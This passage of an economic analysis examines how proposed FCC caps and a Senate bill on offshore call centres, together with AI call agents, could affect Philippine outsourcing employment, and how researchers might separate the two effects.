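The plans could also produce more automation than American employment. Suppose a phone company receives 100 calls an hour, and agents in the Philippines answer 60 of them. To meet a 30% cap, it could hire Americans to answer 30 of those calls, or it could give the 30 to an AI agent. If the FCC left calls answered by software out of the total, the AI agent would have to take about 43, leaving 17 for the Philippines and 40 for the United States. Under either counting rule, the company could use AI to comply without hiring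 any more Americans. It would have a strong incentive to do so, because call centre salaries in the United States can be more than 20 times those in some other countries, according to the Chamber.

The Senate bill would limit this substitution by letting customers transfer from an AI agent to a person in the United States. But that right could also hurt the new supervisory jobs that Philippine outsourcers hope for. A Filipino supervisor could still correct the AI agent in the background, but a customer who asked for a person would have to be transferred to someone in the United States.

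### Separating the American plans from AI

In The Straits Times, Punongbayan suggests that the prospect of restrictions could lead clients to postpone expansion in the Philippines, and that researchers should study this effect separately from automation. The effect could be large, since most of the industry's clients are American. If an American bank cancelled plans for 500 new agents in Cebu, employment totals would not show whether it feared the bill or had bought an AI agent.

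Philippine outsourcing growth had already slowed in 2024, before the Senate bill appeared in the second half of 2025 and the FCC made its proposals in March 2026. The two plans cannot explain that slowdown, but they could have contributed to the weaker growth expected for 2026 and to the lower targets that IBPAP announced in July.

Outsourcers could better distinguish the effects of the US proposals from those of AI by comparing hiring for different clients. The FCC's main proposals cover telecoms and pay-TV companies, so if they are discouraging expansion, hiring for those clients should have weakened after March 2026 compared with hiring for American retailers and banks. The Senate bill covers American employers more broadly, so if it is having the same effect, hiring for American clients should have weakened compared with hiring for British or Australian ones. AI should affect clients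 in all these countries, although some will adopt it sooner than others.

The comparison would still be imperfect because the causes can reinforce each other. A phone company might buy an AI agent because it expects a cap on foreign calls, and then both AI and the FCC would be responsible for the lost jobs. The causes can be hard to separate even in a single case, such as Verizon's. The FCC's plan would cover Verizon, and the notice quotes a customer's complaint about the company's overseas call centre. TTEC's agents lost their Verizon work within about two months of that notice, during a dispute over customer surveys, and Verizon, like any large phone company, could also have been automating its calls at the time.
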